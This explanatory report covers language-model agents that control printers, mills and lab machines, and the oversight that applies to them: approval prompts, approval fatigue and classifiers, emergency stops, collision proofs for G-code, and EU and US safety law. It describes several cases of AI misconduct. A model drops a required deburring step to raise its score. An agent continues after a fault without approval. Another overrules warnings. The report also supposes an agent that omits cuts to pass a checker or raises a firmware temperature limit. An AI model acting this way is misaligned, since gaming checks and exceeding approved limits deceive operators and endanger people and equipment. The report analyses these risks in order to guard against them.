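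If EAA's agent uses tools in an unexpected order, the software only issues a warning, which the agent may ignore. In one experiment, this allowed the agent to repeat a scan because the first was too blurred to use. This approach suits a microscope, where a wrong step wastes a scan. For a heater or a spindle, a warning that the agent can overrule gives no more protection than an instruction in its prompt.

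### What a person can approve

Human approval could in principle catch all of these errors, since a person can look at the spool, the clamps and the bed. How well it works depends on what the approval request includes. "Set nozzle to 290 °C?" gives the owner little information for judging the command. "Raise nozzle from 205 to 290 °C; loaded material PLA; usual maximum 230 °C" makes the error obvious, but software with that information could have refused the command without asking the owner.

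Human approval is most valuable for confirming facts that the software can't check. Glama's server has a person confirm every print partly because the bed may not be clear even when the last job is reported as finished. But an owner who confirms by phone from work can't see the bed either, so including a current photo of it in the request would help more than adding another confirmation button.

People also stop reading permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.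 The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The participants worked at a keyboard in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. An operator standing beside a mill might pay more attention. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product that replaces most approvals with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session is a bad sign for live control. An agent that asks for approval after each layer of a 200-layer print would reach 50 requests a quarter of the way through.

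The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, or about one in nine, whereas a fixed limit such as a range check blocks every number above its maximum. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

It may work better to ask users for approval less often, with each request covering more of the work. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual commands. They probably rejected some plans over taste rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people do read plans. In EAA, the owner can require approval for any tool, but by default the software requires it only for the riskiest tools, which run code written by the model.

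JARVIS takes this approach furthest. The agent first ran the whole job in a simulation of the workbench, which exposed five faults before it used any material, and a person then approved the plan with one typed sentence. Approving all 42 steps at once avoids the fatigue, but it can't cover problems that arise during the run. In this case, a control in the printer's software stopped responding. The agent found that the circuit was within 0.2 mm of its intended position and decided to carry on. That decision was reasonable for this board, but nobody had approved it.

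### What an emergency stop can prevent

Throughout the JARVIS run, a person stood beside the robot arm's emergency stop, as the laboratory's rules require. Such a button is useful because a person can press it without diagnosing the problem. They only have to see that something is wrong and reach the button in time.

Whether an operator can stop a machine tool in time depends mostly on its speed. If the operator takes one second to notice a wrong move and press the stop button, the tool travels about a third of a metre in a rapid move, but only 17 mm at 1 metre a minute. At full speed, the button therefore mainly limits the damage after the first impact. Zhou and colleagues run every new robot arm movement at reduced speed first, and the same practice gives a machinist a chance to stop a bad program before the tool reaches the clamp.

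Stopping also takes time, and the safest way to stop differs between machines. Aborting a program on the sputtering system starts a shutdown that lasts about 30 seconds, so the agent receives a reply long before the machine is safe. An unanswered message box can delay that shutdown until somebody closes it. When a fault paused the program instead of aborting it, no valve closed and the gas kept flowing. On a lathe, a heavy chuck may keep turning after the motor loses power, and a printer's nozzle stays hot enough to cause burns for some minutes.

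An agent should be able to request a stop, and Glama's server rightly lets it cancel a print or switch off a heater without approval, though this will occasionally ruin a part. But the request travels through software, so it fails if the network or the program has failed. A physical emergency stop should work without either, and a later section covers what safety rules require of such devices. An owner who starts prints from another building can't reach the emergency stop, so the firmware's temperature protection and a heater timer have to work on their own.

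## Can a program be shown to be free of collisions before it runs?

Ordinary commercial simulators can show that a program hits nothing in a digital model of the machine, but the real tool may still hit something if the clamps, the tool or the zero point differ from that model. A May 2026 paper proposes proving mathematically that a language model's G-code is free of collisions. However, the proof would depend on the same digital model, the paper reports no test of the method, and its published rules can allow a rapid move through a thin wall of metal.

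### Playing the program through a digital model

A machining simulator starts with 3D models of everything that could collide: the machine's moving parts, the tool, its holder, the clamps, and the block of raw material, called the stock. The software reads the program line by line, moves the digital tool along its path, and removes the material the cutter passes through. It raises an alarm if, for example, the holder overlaps a clamp. At the end, it can compare the remaining stock with the design.

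This reveals errors that are hard to find in the code, such as a rapid move into a vice or a tool so short that its holder rubs against the wall of a deep pocket. It would also have shown that ChatGPT's rewritten program left out a pocket.

The collisions a simulator can catch depend on what its digital model includes. Siemens, which makes machine controllers, describes a simulator that includes the axes, tools, holders, clamps and workpiece. It runs each program through the same control logic as the real machine, which helps with differences in dialect. The simulator in *MillBill* includes only the cutter and the block. MillBill does a rough check that the holder has room before it chooses which side to cut from, but it doesn't check the finished path for holder collisions.

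The software also needs to record which metal is left, and one way is to divide the block into small cubes. Chakal, Kaarlela and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber-Physical Machine Tool Framework with a Real-Time Machining Process Digital Twin*, split a block measuring 125 × 175 × 50 mm into about 2.3 million cubes, each 0.78 mm wide. Their software updated this model 20 times a second with the tool position from a Haas mill. For ten holes programmed to be 50 mm deep, the depth in the model differed from the programmed depth by 0.16 mm on average and 0.67 mm at most, but nobody measured the real holes.

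Smaller cubes give more detail but take much more computing time. Halving the width of the cubes multiplies their number by eight, and in one test it slowed the display from 39 frames a second to 2.3. Even then, the software may miss a cut thinner than a cube. MillBill avoids this problem when it scores a program by keeping a list of every cutter movement and calculating, for any point on the part, whether the cutter passed through it.

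A language model can also use a simulator's findings to revise its program. On one of MillBill's parts, the first program gouged 7.5% of the surface. The language model then removed the operation meant to take off sharp edges. The second program scored higher, with no gouges and 99.9% of the surface within tolerance, but it left sharp edges that the plan had called for removing. Across all 100 parts, allowing a second attempt raised the average score from 95.6% to 97.2%, and a third added only 0.2 points.

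### Matching the model to the real set-up

A program can pass its simulation in the office and then run on a machine that is set up differently. For example, the operator may fit a longer clamp because the usual one is in use elsewhere. Johann (2026), in *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining*, notes that the digital workflow often ends once a program reaches the shop floor. The article describes work by ModuleWorks and the machine builder Chiron to put digital models and collision checks into the machine's controller. It also shows a camera that views the working area before machining starts. The article is a supplier's account of its own product, published in the trade magazine *American Machinist* under the name of ModuleWorks, which sells collision-checking software.

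A camera can reveal a clamp that is missing from the digital model, but it is less likely to show that a clamp is 3 mm out of place, especially behind metal chips and coolant. A touch probe, a sensor that the machine moves until it meets a surface, gives a more precise position, but only for the surfaces it touches. The circuit-board agent built by Zhou and colleagues instead uses a 3D scanner to rescan its bench before every run and check that the digital model still matches.

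Some systems keep checking for collisions while the machine runs. ModuleWorks (2018) describes one for Chiron machines that combines real axis positions with models of the tools, jaws and clamps. A controller calculates its positions slightly in advance to keep motion smooth, and according to Siemens, the software passes these future positions to the digital model. Half a second of warning, during which a rapid move at 20 metres a minute covers 167 mm, gives ordinary software time to stop the machine. Siemens' *CNC safety through Digital Twin* describes a similar system that two master's students at KU Leuven developed for ASCO, a Belgian maker of aircraft parts.

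Checking during the run also covers programs edited after the office simulation. But the software still compares the tool's position with that of a digital clamp, so it gives no warning if the real clamp is somewhere else.

### How a proof would work

*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* argues that simulation cannot prove mathematically that G-code is safe. It proposes having a language model draft the G-code, as in GLLM, and then having a program called a prover check the draft with separation logic.

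Computer scientists developed separation logic to prove that two parts of a program never use the same piece of memory. Its main symbol is \*, and "A \* B" means that A and B are true of separate regions of memory. *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (Lee, 2026) applies the idea to the space inside a machine tool. If the cutter and a clamp would occupy the same small region of space, the statement that they are separate is false, and the software has found a collision.

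The proposed system would work in five steps:

1. Software reads 3D models of the part, the block and the clamps, and gives their positions to the language model together with the tool's size and the machine's limits of travel.
2. The language model writes a program.
3. A parser, which is ordinary software that interprets the G-code, divides the workspace into a grid of cells and turns each movement into a set of cells.
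4. The prover checks the movements in order.
5. If one fails, the software sends the language model the line number and the smallest box that contains the conflict, and the model tries again.

Every cell is in one of four states: tool, environment (clamps and other fixed objects), stock or empty. The cells a movement needs come from this formula:

```
padded path = path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin
```

The symbol ⊕ stands for a Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one shape to every point of another. In effect, the software sweeps the tool's shape along the path and thickens the result by the margin on every side. A cutter 10 mm wide with a 2 mm margin therefore occupies a strip 14 mm wide. The margin allows for small physical errors, such as motor lag, spindle wobble and tool bending.

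The rules differ for rapid and cutting moves:

| | Rapid move (G0) | Cutting move (G1) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed path | The whole box between start and end | A straight line |
| Cells the padded path may enter | Empty | Empty or stock |
| Change to the stock | None | Stock in the padded path becomes empty |

The box is there because some machines drive each axis at its own top speed during a rapid move. One axis then arrives before another, and the tool follows a bent path that the G-code does not specify.

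### One clamp, worked through

Suppose a block is 120 mm long and 50 mm wide, with its top at Z0. A clamp sits on it and occupies X 40–50, Y 15–25 and Z 0–12, all in millimetres. The cutter has a radius of 5 mm and the margin is 2 mm. The tool is at X20 Y20 Z5, to the left of the clamp, and the next cut is on the right. The language model writes:

```
G0 X70
```

The software works out the space this move needs and compares it with the clamp:

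```
tool centre      X 20–70   Y 20      Z 5 and above
add radius 5     X 15–75   Y 15–25   Z 5 and above
add margin 2     X 13–77   Y 13–27   Z 3 and above
clamp            X 40–50   Y 15–25   Z 0–12
conflict box     X 40–50   Y 15–25   Z 3–12
```

The prover rejects the move, and the language model receives the conflict box. The paper's sample message also includes a suggestion to lift the tool before moving it sideways.

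The language model might now try "G0 X70 Z15", which goes up and across in a single move. The prover would refuse this too, because the box between start and end still includes the low positions beside the clamp. Three separate moves solve the problem:

```
G0 Z15
G0 X70
G0 Z5
```

The first move goes straight up, with its padded edge at X27, well short of the clamp. The second crosses over the clamp, with its lowest padded point at Z13, 1 mm above the clamp's top. The third comes down on the other side, with its padded edge at X63, clear of the clamp.

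A cutting move may enter the block but must avoid the clamp. If the tool is 2 mm deep at X70 and cuts back towards the clamp, "G1 X58" passes the check because the tool's padded edge stops at X51. "G1 X56" fails because the padded edge reaches X49, although the cutter itself would stop 1 mm short of the clamp.

That refusal is sensible, but it contradicts the paper's claim that the prover gives "zero-false-positive" feedback. A margin makes the prover refuse some moves that would probably have been safe, and so does the box around rapid moves when the machine travels in a straight line.

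### How the software can lose a wall

The rule for cutting moves has a more serious flaw. After a cut, the software deletes all the stock in the padded path, including the 2 mm on each side that the cutter did not touch, so the digital block has less metal than the real one.

After a single cut, the margin on the next rapid move usually compensates for the extra stock the software deleted. Suppose the cutter makes a slot centred on Y20, removing the metal from Y15 to Y25, and the software deletes everything from Y13 to Y27. A rapid move to Y22 would drive the cutter 2 mm into the slot's wall. The prover rejects this move because the padded path reaches Y29 and the digital block still has stock beyond Y27.

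Two slots side by side remove this protection. Both slots below run in the X direction, away from the clamp, and are 10 mm deep:

```
slot 1, centre Y20    cutter removes Y 15–25    software deletes Y 13–27
slot 2, centre Y33    cutter removes Y 28–38    software deletes Y 26–40
wall between them     real: Y 25–28             digital: none
```

The real block has a wall 3 mm thick between the slots, but the digital block has none. Suppose the language model outputs "G0 Y20" while the tool is at the bottom of the second slot, without a command to lift it first. The padded path runs from Y13 to Y40, and the prover finds every cell empty and approves the move. On the machine, the cutter would go sideways through the wall at full speed, destroying the wall and probably the cutter too.

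With a 2 mm margin, this can happen to any wall up to 4 mm thick between two cuts, or up to 2 mm thick between a cut and open air. Walls this thin are common in heat sinks and aircraft parts. A cautious user might choose a larger margin to protect the clamps, but that makes the problem worse.

Deleting only the metal the cutter reached would keep the wall in the digital block. But the prover would then reject a rapid move out of a slot, because the padded path would overlap the walls on both sides. The program would have to lift the tool with a cutting move first. At 300 mm a minute, a 12 mm lift takes 2.4 seconds, a delay worth accepting to keep the digital block accurate.

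### What the guarantee rests on

Even with that rule repaired, the proof would apply only to the objects and positions the software received. In the clamp example, "G1 X58" leaves 3 mm between the cutter and the clamp. If the operator has set the zero point 4 mm too close to the clamp, the proof still succeeds, but the cutter goes 1 mm into the clamp. The proof also succeeds if the holder has a 16 mm cutter instead of a 10 mm one, though the larger cutter reaches the clamp's edge.

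Getting the clamps into the digital model is also unfinished. The published code reads a 3D file and prints the radius and centre of each cylinder and sphere, but it prints no coordinates for flat surfaces, which make up most of a vice. The researchers tried it on a reference part from NIST, the US standards institute, and it listed the part's 139 surfaces. The paper then uses one of the part's cylinders as its example of a clamp. The code cannot tell a part from a clamp, so a person has to label them.

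A mistake in the parser would also undermine the proof, because the prover doesn't check the cells the parser gives it. Lee's version handles only rapid moves, straight cuts and simple assignments, so other software would first have to convert arcs and drilling cycles. Lee's version also has no command for units. If the parser read the numbers as millimetres while the machine was still set to inches, the prover could approve the earlier program that plunges 50.8 mm instead of 2 mm.

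Researchers are working on more trustworthy parsers. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* credits Tekriwal and Sottile with the first computer-checked definition of what a subset of G-code commands means, and with an interpreter proved to follow that definition. This would help with errors in reading the commands but not with misplaced clamps.

The method does not cover some other dangers. A cutting move includes a feed rate, but no rule uses it, so a cut ten times too fast passes, as does a cut with the spindle stopped. The method does not calculate heat or cutting force. A cut that is too heavy can pull the block out of its clamps, and every position in the digital model is then wrong.

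The prover also has no separate state for metal that must remain. It labels both finished surfaces and waste as "stock", so a program can pass even if it cuts the part in half or never touches the block. If the software counted the tool holder as part of the tool, a cutting move that pushed the holder into the block would pass as ordinary cutting.

### Does the correction loop have to end?

The loop is not guaranteed to end, because it stops only when the whole program passes the prover's check, and the paper sets no limit on the number of attempts. The paper predicts that the language model will "rapidly" converge on a safe path but gives no evidence. The model could alternate between two paths that each hit a different clamp. If the requested slot runs underneath a clamp, no correct program exists and the loop could continue indefinitely.

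The language model could also remove the conflict by leaving out the cut that causes it. The shorter program would pass the prover's check, but the part would lack a feature. A workshop would therefore need to compare the finished shape with the design as well as check for collisions. It would also need to limit the number of attempts, as GLLM and MillBill do, after which a person would look at the last conflict box and decide whether to move the clamp.

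The paper reports no experiment showing how often any of this happens. Its results are formulas and sample messages, apart from the list of surfaces from the NIST part. No language model wrote a program for it, no prover checked one and no machine cut a part. The conclusion states that the architecture "successfully yields" verified toolpaths, but the future work section calls experimental validation "an ongoing effort". Lee's companion paper works through a clamp example by hand on a line of eleven cells.

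### Simulation and proof compared

Proof and simulation have more in common than the proposal suggests. Once the parser has turned a move into cells, the prover checks whether two finite sets share a member, and a simulator that uses a grid does much the same. A geometric simulator normally gives the same answer every time it runs the same program, although Lee describes simulations as often "stochastic", meaning that they involve chance. Lee also calls the new method a complement to simulation, which is a fairer description.

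The proposal adds some useful rules. The padded path covers the whole movement, whereas a simulator that samples the tool's position at intervals could miss a thin clamp. MillBill's simulator also covers the whole movement, without using a grid. The box around each rapid move allows for the tool taking a bent path. Separation logic lets the prover check a movement using only the cells it enters. Lee expects this to reduce repeated testing when a program changes, but gives no measurements.

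Machines with two tools may benefit most. Lee's method gives each tool its own region and treats the space where they exchange a part as a shared resource. A tool must claim that space before entering and leave it empty before the other tool can claim it.

The grid could need a lot of memory. The mill that Chakal and colleagues used can move 406 × 356 × 381 mm, a volume that would take about 55 million cells at 1 mm or 55 billion at 0.1 mm. Lee describes cells that match the machine's smallest step, and if that step were 0.01 mm, the grid would have 55 trillion cells. Software can save memory by grouping empty cells together, and the proposal lists better data structures as future work.

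| | Simulation | Separation-logic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions covered | Tool, holder, clamps and moving machine parts, if the digital model includes them | Tool against clamps and stock, with a margin |
| Finished shape | Can compare it with the design | Does not check it |
| Force, heat and wear | Absent from a purely geometric simulator | Absent |
| Cost | About 16 minutes a part in *MillBill*, including planning and toolpaths | Not measured; ten times finer cells means 1,000 times as many |
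| Readiness | On sale, including versions that run on the machine | Formulas and part of the software that reads 3D models |

A workshop therefore needs a simulator to check AI-written G-code today. Its software could use the margin and the box around rapid moves without any new logic.

The proposal's next planned step is a comparison with VERICUT, a commercial simulator, on large industrial programs. A good test would include safe programs as well as planted collisions. It should also include a thin wall between two slots, and a clamp that sits a few millimetres from its position in the digital model. If that offset were larger than the margin, both methods could approve the program and the tool could still hit the clamp.

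## What do machine safety rules require of an AI that gives commands?

Machine safety rules require little of an AI that only gives ordinary commands. They apply mainly to the machine, whose guards, door locks and emergency stops must protect people whatever program is running. The rules become much stricter if the AI takes over a safety function, such as deciding when a door may open. Hobby printers have fewer protections than industrial machines, and EU machinery law places few duties on a home user who connects an agent to a printer.

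### How engineers grade a door lock

A safety function is a protective task that a control system performs, such as keeping the spindle from turning while the door is open. Functional safety is the discipline of making such functions reliable enough and stating how reliable they are.

The simplest version of this door lock has one switch on the door and one relay that cuts power to the spindle. If the relay's contacts weld together, the spindle keeps turning when someone opens the door, and nobody knows about the fault until then. A better version has two switches, two relays, and a circuit that compares them. If one relay sticks, the other still cuts the power, and the circuit prevents the machine from restarting until someone repairs the fault.

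ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related control systems, places the second design in Category 3, in which a single fault does not disable the protection. The standard also grades each safety function from a to e by its average chance of a dangerous failure per hour:

| Performance level | Chance of dangerous failure per hour | At worst, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
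| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours |

Designers choose the level from how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. On a mill that runs 4,000 hours a year, a level d lock should fail dangerously at most once in 250 years.

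Manufacturers can estimate these rates for relays and switches by testing many of them until they wear out. For conventional software, engineers write a specification and check the code against it. Neither method suits a language model. Its errors depend on the prompt, the same prompt can produce different answers, and its provider may replace it with a new version. Nobody can check its billions of parameters against a specification.

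Suppose an agent checks once a minute whether the door is closed and gets it wrong once in 10,000 checks, which is far better than the agents described earlier. That is 0.006 errors an hour, or 6,000 times the limit for level d. Proving by testing alone that an agent meets the limit would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, by the 3 / n formula used earlier for print jobs. One machine would have to run continuously for about 340 years, and the test would have to start over for each new version of the model.

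### Ordinary command or safety function?

The practical solution is to let the agent run the machine but keep it out of the circuits that protect people. The same agent can be on either side of this line, depending on its task:

| What the agent does | Is it performing a safety function? |
|---|---|
| Changes the feed rate while the door is locked | No, the locked door protects the operator |
| Requests a stop because a reading looks wrong | No, if the machine's own protections work without it |
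| Unlocks the door when it judges that the spindle has stopped | Yes |
| Watches a camera and stops the machine when a person comes close | Yes, if people rely on it for protection |

An ordinary command can still make a guard ineffective. A lathe's window can absorb only a limited amount of energy, and an agent that raises the spindle speed could send a loose part through it, as happened in the Oregon accident. The guard protects the operator only if the speed stays within what the guard can withstand. Limiting the speed is therefore a safety function, so the limit belongs in the machine's safety controls, not in the agent's prompt.

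### Using a language model before the machine runs

A robot study from April 2026 keeps the language model out of the live safety decision. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, had a model read ISO 13849-1 and help turn it into a rule for a robot that works near people. Engineers are meant to check the rule before ordinary code enforces it:

```
safe if:  distance to person ≥ top speed × response time + braking margin
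braking margin = 1.5 × the robot's longest braking distance
```

If a person and the robot approach each other at 2 metres a second, the system takes 58 milliseconds to respond, and the robot needs 0.2 metres to brake, then the minimum distance between them is 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.42 metres. The code stops the robot below this distance and slows it down a little further out.

Two identical small computers do this work in parallel and monitor each other. Over 10,000 cycles, the average response took 35 to 40 milliseconds and the slowest took 58. When the researchers deliberately caused faults, the system detected a frozen AI chip in 2 milliseconds and a drop in voltage in 38. It took 2 seconds to detect a faulty sensor because they had set a long delay to avoid false alarms. If a person and a robot were closing at 2 metres a second, the gap between them would shrink by 4 metres in that time, and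 safety would depend on the other computer.

Fixed code makes the decision, but a neural network supplies the distance by finding people in camera images. The paper does not report how often the network misses someone. Two computers that run the same network could miss the same partly hidden worker, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. The timing test was also short, since 10,000 cycles at that speed last about six minutes.

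The study did not measure how accurately the language model interpreted the standard either. A standard does not give a particular robot's braking distance, so an engineer has to check that the model's figure is not fabricated. Huang and colleagues describe a "practical implementation path" towards Category 3 and level d but do not claim full certification. A machine-tool builder could use a model in the same way to draft the conditions for unlocking a door, then have an engineer verify them and build them into a conventional lock.

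### What the EU will require from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machine tools and explicitly includes 3D printers, although it excludes ordinary office machines. It also excludes machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, so some experimental rigs are probably exempt.

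Several of its requirements matter for agents, although none mentions language models:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Neither errors in the control logic nor a lost network connection may do so.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode.
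- The machine must record changes to its software and configuration.

Under the first requirement, a manufacturer cannot assume that only its own software will send commands. If an agent running on a laptop could start a mill with the door open, the mill would have a design fault. The requirement covers only danger to people, so it would not help an owner whose agent ruins a part.

The regulation does not require owners to upgrade machines already on the market, so agents will work for years with machines that never had to meet the new rule on connected devices.

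More specific standards set out these general duties in detail for one type of machine. ISO 16090-1 covers milling machines and machining centres, and ISO/ASTM 52938-1 covers laser powder-bed printers. When the EU has officially listed a standard, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Ordinary mills and printers are not on the regulation's list of higher-risk products, so their manufacturers can assess them without an outside body.

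### Does a language model count as "self-evolving"?

The rules are stricter for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for such systems built into a machine. An independent body must assess these systems before sale. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm this requirement. The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Where such software makes safety decisions, the machine must store data about those decisions for a year.

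It is unclear whether this rule covers a model that stops learning before it reaches the customer. The word "evolving" suggests a system that keeps changing, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed while it controls a machine. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that training is a form of evolution and that most machine-learning components in safety roles will probably need to comply. Testing companies would gain business from that reading, but it has a sensible purpose, because a fixed model can still respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar situation.

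Official guidance has not settled the question, and it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, experts had approved a chapter on cybersecurity but not the text on AI safety functions. Industry groups asked to postpone the outside assessments until at least 24 months after the guidance is complete, but the European trade union confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed this.

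The stricter rule applies only to systems that ensure a safety function, so it does not cover an agent that only writes G-code or changes feed rates.

### Why the AI Act now leaves machinery to another law

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including some AI used as a safety component in products. Machinery containing such AI would have had to meet two sets of technical rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed this when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The Machinery Regulation is now the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, and the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to that AI.

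The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change, arguing that robust requirements are necessary where AI protects workers.

The change leaves more than 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full but these AI requirements do not. This gap is not mainly due to the move to a different law, because the amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to the same date. The larger uncertainty is how strong the new requirements will be, since the Commission still has to write them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to limit their liability by assessing risks against current technical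 standards and considering the latest science.

### What US employers must do

OSHA's machine-guarding rules require US employers to protect workers from moving parts, flying chips and sparks. A missing guard violates these rules whether a machinist, CAM software or a language model wrote the program.

States can help employers as well as enforce safety rules. Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington L&I Points Employers to Checklist for Machine Purchases and Guarding* (2026) describes a checklist from Washington State's regulator, which also offers free, confidential visits to help employers find machine hazards. A workshop could request a visit before connecting an agent to a mill.

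### Who answers for an injury?

Suppose a workshop connects an agent to a mill whose manufacturer never planned for one, and a machinist is injured. Under EU rules, responsibility would depend largely on what failed:

| What failed | Who would probably have to answer |
|---|---|
| The original door lock let the spindle start with the door open | The manufacturer |
| The workshop rewired the lock so that the agent could open it | The workshop, which may take on the manufacturer's duties |
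| A company sold the mill, a loading robot and the agent as one system, and they worked together unsafely | That company, as manufacturer of the combined machine |
| Someone had removed the guard and the employer let work continue | The employer |

More than one party may be responsible, and national courts would decide who pays compensation. Occupational Health & Safety's *Company Fined After Poorly Guarded Planer Partially Severs Worker's Fingers* (2026) describes a British case in which a company was fined over a wood planer whose access doors had no interlocking guards, leaving the blades within a worker's reach. No AI was involved, but an employer could hardly defend the same omission by blaming an agent for starting the machine.

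The second case in the table depends on what the regulation calls a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make certain extra protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety controls. Anyone who makes such a modification at work takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including assessing it and declaring that it complies.

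Having an agent send a mill the same kind of program that a person could send would probably not meet this test, but letting the agent start jobs unattended might. When a machinist always pressed start, they knew when the mill would move, but a colleague cleaning it may not expect a remote start. The workshop has probably not made a substantial modification if the existing door lock prevents a remote start during cleaning, but it probably has if the mill needs a new sensor connected to its safety controls.

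The manufacturer cannot avoid responsibility by leaving agents out of the manual, because it must also design for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Thousands of people have shown interest in free software that connects agents to printers, so it is becoming harder to argue that this use is unforeseeable.

The regulation exempts hobbyists who modify their own machines for private use from the manufacturer's duties. The exemption does not protect them from a neighbour's claim under national law if an unattended printer starts a fire. The neighbour might also have a claim against the printer's manufacturer if a defect contributed to the fire.

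### Weaker protection on hobby printers

Many filament printers have an open frame, so they have no door to lock. This is partly reasonable because their motors are weak, but it leaves the hot nozzle within reach. The EU rules also allow a machine to have no emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk. Manufacturers must at least give consumers the essential safety information on paper.

The more serious difference is in overheating protection. On a typical hobby printer, one temperature sensor, one control chip and one electronic switch manage the nozzle heater, and the firmware that carries out the G-code also provides the temperature protection. If the switch fails in the "on" position, the firmware may detect the rising temperature but be unable to turn the heater off. Such a printer would not meet the Category 3 requirement that a single fault must not disable the protection.

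An agent that can edit the firmware's settings can weaken this protection further. Klipper reads a printer's maximum temperature from a configuration file, so an agent with permission to change that file could raise the limit before sending the command. Workplace rules would not require anyone to check a private owner's setup at home. A thermal fuse in the heater's power supply would set a limit that no command could change, because it cuts the power at a fixed temperature even if the firmware or the switch has failed.
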